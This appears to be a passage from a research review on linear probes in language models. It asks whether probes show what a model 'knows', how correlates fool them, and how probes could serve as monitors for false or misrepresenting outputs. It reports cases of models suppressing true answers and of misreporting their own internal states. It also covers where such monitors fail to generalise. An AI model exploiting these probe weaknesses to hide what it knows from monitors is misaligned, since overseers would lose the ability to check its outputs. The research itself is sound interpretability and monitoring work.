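Researchers can stop a linear probe from working out the answer from its ingredients by choosing a question whose answer no weighted sum of those ingredients can give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) did this with stories about two quantities, one high and one low. The answer depended on which quantity was high and which way round a rule was stated, and reversing either one reversed the answer. In a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, a linear probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 100% accuracy in later layers. When the prompt stated the answer directly, a probe could read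 it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model combined the ingredients in between. The paper notes that the probe could still be relying on more complex features, and that the test doesn't show whether the model uses the result.

The probe may also read something that only accompanies the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) gives an example from models that write out their reasoning. On one task, a probe could read the next answer the model would mention with 91% to 97% accuracy in later layers, but its accuracy for the final answer was only about 20%. If the next answer mentioned is usually also the final answer, a probe trained on final answers could do well just by detecting the next mention.

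### Telling the explanations apart

The usual test, steering the output with the probe's direction, is a poor way to choose between these explanations. Steering should leave the "Yes" or "No" unchanged if the model has the answer but that output doesn't depend on it, and also if the probe has read a correlate that doesn't affect the model's output. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to test steering on an output that does depend on the answer.

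A better experiment would use a question that the model answers badly in one format, such as "Yes or No", and well in another, such as a choice between two arrows. The correct answer would depend on two inputs in such a way that no weighted sum of them can produce it. The researcher would balance the examples so that wording and other correlates don't predict the answer, then ask the question in both formats while changing the activation along the probe's direction at a middle layer.

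| Explanation | Linear probe when a weighted sum can't combine the ingredients | Editing a correlate but not the answer | Effect on the format the model answers well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the answer but fails to express it | Succeeds after some layer | Probe's score stays the same | Answer changes |
| The probe combines the ingredients | Fails | Probe's score stays the same | Answer may change, if the model combines them in this format |
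| The probe reads a correlate | May succeed, if the correlate is still there | Probe's score changes | No change, unless the model uses the correlate too |

The intervention has to come before the model produces its answer, and the examples must make the same internal answer relevant in both formats. Ding and Zhang used both formats, but they intervened after the last layer and looked at the "Yes" and "No" answers.

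In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy in the language model Minerva-7B. Deleting the probe's direction restored the true answer in none of 25 cases where the model had suppressed it, while deleting a direction associated with the false answer restored it in 11. The 11 restored answers are good evidence that the false-answer direction affects the model's answers. The failure to restore any by deleting the probe's direction is less informative, because there is no obvious reason why deleting a truth signal should make a model give the true answer.

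### Measuring what else a probe responds to

The test for correlates is the easiest to carry out because it only requires changing the text. Klein (2026) used it in *Decodability Is Not Validity* to compare equally accurate probes. Let the target T and a correlated "nuisance" N each be 0 or 1. A probe whose score is T and a probe whose score is T + 0.5N both rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have a perfect AUROC. But only the second probe's score changes when N changes and T doesn't.

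Klein used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of target and nuisance. In the main experiment, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of training examples. For each pair, he trained standard linear probes at seven depths using several methods, then used versions of the texts edited to change only the nuisance. People wrote the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the rest. Two language models checked the edits, and Klein kept only those that both accepted.

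The table shows how far these edits moved the score, as a percentage of the average gap between the two target classes. Each range covers the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, to within 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
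| Negative product review | Use of negation | 3–12% | 2–11% |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 11–22% | 6–25% |

For some of the best probes of a reviewer's opinion of the service, rewriting only the comments about food moved the score most of the way to the opposite verdict. More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to content they should ignore. Across settings, the rank correlation between accuracy and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38.

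The two kinds of product-review edit show that the problem comes from the probes' training data. Ordinary negative reviews use negation more than twice as often as positive ones (64% against 30%), while first-person wording is about equally common in both. Yet first-person wording shifted the probes more when the training data linked it to negative reviews. With balanced training data, the systematic shifts mostly disappeared, except for restaurants, where the directions for food and service were already similar.

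Klein also tried choosing probes by how well they worked on examples where the target and nuisance disagreed. This reduced sensitivity in every setting when the candidates included probes trained after removing the nuisance directions. Sensitivity fell from 69% to 34% for restaurants in Qwen and from 22% to 3% for occupations, while average AUROC fell by at most 0.007. The method needs labels for the nuisance, so it can't protect against correlates that nobody has thought of.

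The two models that checked the edits often disagreed, and some accepted edits to negation also changed the strength of the opinion. More importantly, sensitivity to a nuisance doesn't by itself rule out the proxy reading. A network might mix food and service in its own judgements, and a probe that copied its decoder would then mix them too. Klein's experiment tests whether the score measures the concept in its label, but not what the model computes with it.

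### Knowledge and belief

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann have questioned whether probes can measure a model's beliefs at all. They found that truth probes fail on negated sentences. Because of this finding, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) judges probes mainly by how well they transfer to new kinds of data. Levinstein and Herrmann also object on conceptual grounds that many properties, such as being widely accepted, coincide with truth on a set of labelled sentences, and accuracy on that set can't show which of them the probe has found.

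They leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs. They argue that even for a system trained only to predict text, keeping track of the truth could be a good way to do so. Whether a model does this is an empirical question. Their later standards for belief require coherence as well as uniformity. For example, a probe that labels a sentence true should label its negation false. Coherence is a useful test, but a probe could pass it by reading a consistent property other than truth.

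On the locator reading, a probe's success therefore shows only that the answer is available in the activations, which isn't enough to claim that a model "knows" an answer it doesn't give. To support that claim, researchers need evidence that the network does something similar to the probe with the information and that this affects its behaviour, as Harding's criterion of use requires. The behaviour affected can be something other than the answer the model gave, just as a person who misspeaks still knows the right answer if it guides what they do next.

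*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a model trained to update its estimates of what a user prefers. Replacing the activation for one estimate with a typical activation for another made the model's recommendations partly follow the new estimate, while a random replacement barely changed them. In the upper layers, probes could still read the estimate, but changing it no longer steered the recommendations. It is therefore reasonable to call the estimate at the earlier layers a "belief", at least in the limited sense that it affects what the model recommends. A probe's success alone wouldn't justify the word, because probes also succeed in the upper layers, where the estimate no longer has this effect.

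A probe's mistakes can also mislead researchers about what a model believes. When a probe reads the wrong value, the model may have a false belief or the probe may be guessing. *whack a mole with a broken hammer* proposes training two new probes on separate halves of the data to tell which. In its counting experiment, the new probes agreed on only 34% of the cases that the first probe got wrong. This suggests that the model kept no count, although the first probe had been 79% to 93% confident. Agreement would be weaker evidence of a false belief, because both new probes could have learned the same misleading correlate.

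In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods are too fragile to settle questions about beliefs, and want researchers to ground their claims in severe tests of behaviour across realistic situations. The causal questions support part of their case, since changing the answer format was more informative than any of the interventions. But we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model has the answer and fails to give it, or works it out only when the format helps.

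### Using a probe as a detector

Someone who wants to detect false statements or wrong answers may not care whether the model uses the signal a probe reads, but the probe has to be reliable on new inputs. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) proposes reading statements such as "Greg is a nurse" from a model's activations to monitor for outputs that misrepresent what the model was told.

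Probes can provide information that a model's own reports don't, which is a good reply to the objection that a probe isn't the network's own decoder. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's activations and asked where they had done it. A probe could recover the location even when the model reported the wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha used a probe to correct their Pythia model by pushing the activation towards the probe's answer whenever the two disagreed, which raised accuracy from 32% to 75%. This correction works whether or not the unmodified model uses the direction they pushed along.

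A probe's accuracy on examples similar to its training data is weak evidence that it will be reliable on new inputs. Ding and Zhang's probes were at least 95% accurate on each of five wordings of their questions, yet a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67% on the others. The right answer can also be more difficult to read on harder problems. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the AUROC for reading the right answer at one layer fell from 0.98 on problems of size 16 to 0.54 on problems of size 256.

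A probe may stay reliable for longer if the model's performance depends on the signal the probe reads, because further training is then more likely to preserve that signal. An unused signal can change or disappear without making the model perform worse, so anyone relying on one should retest the probe whenever the model changes.
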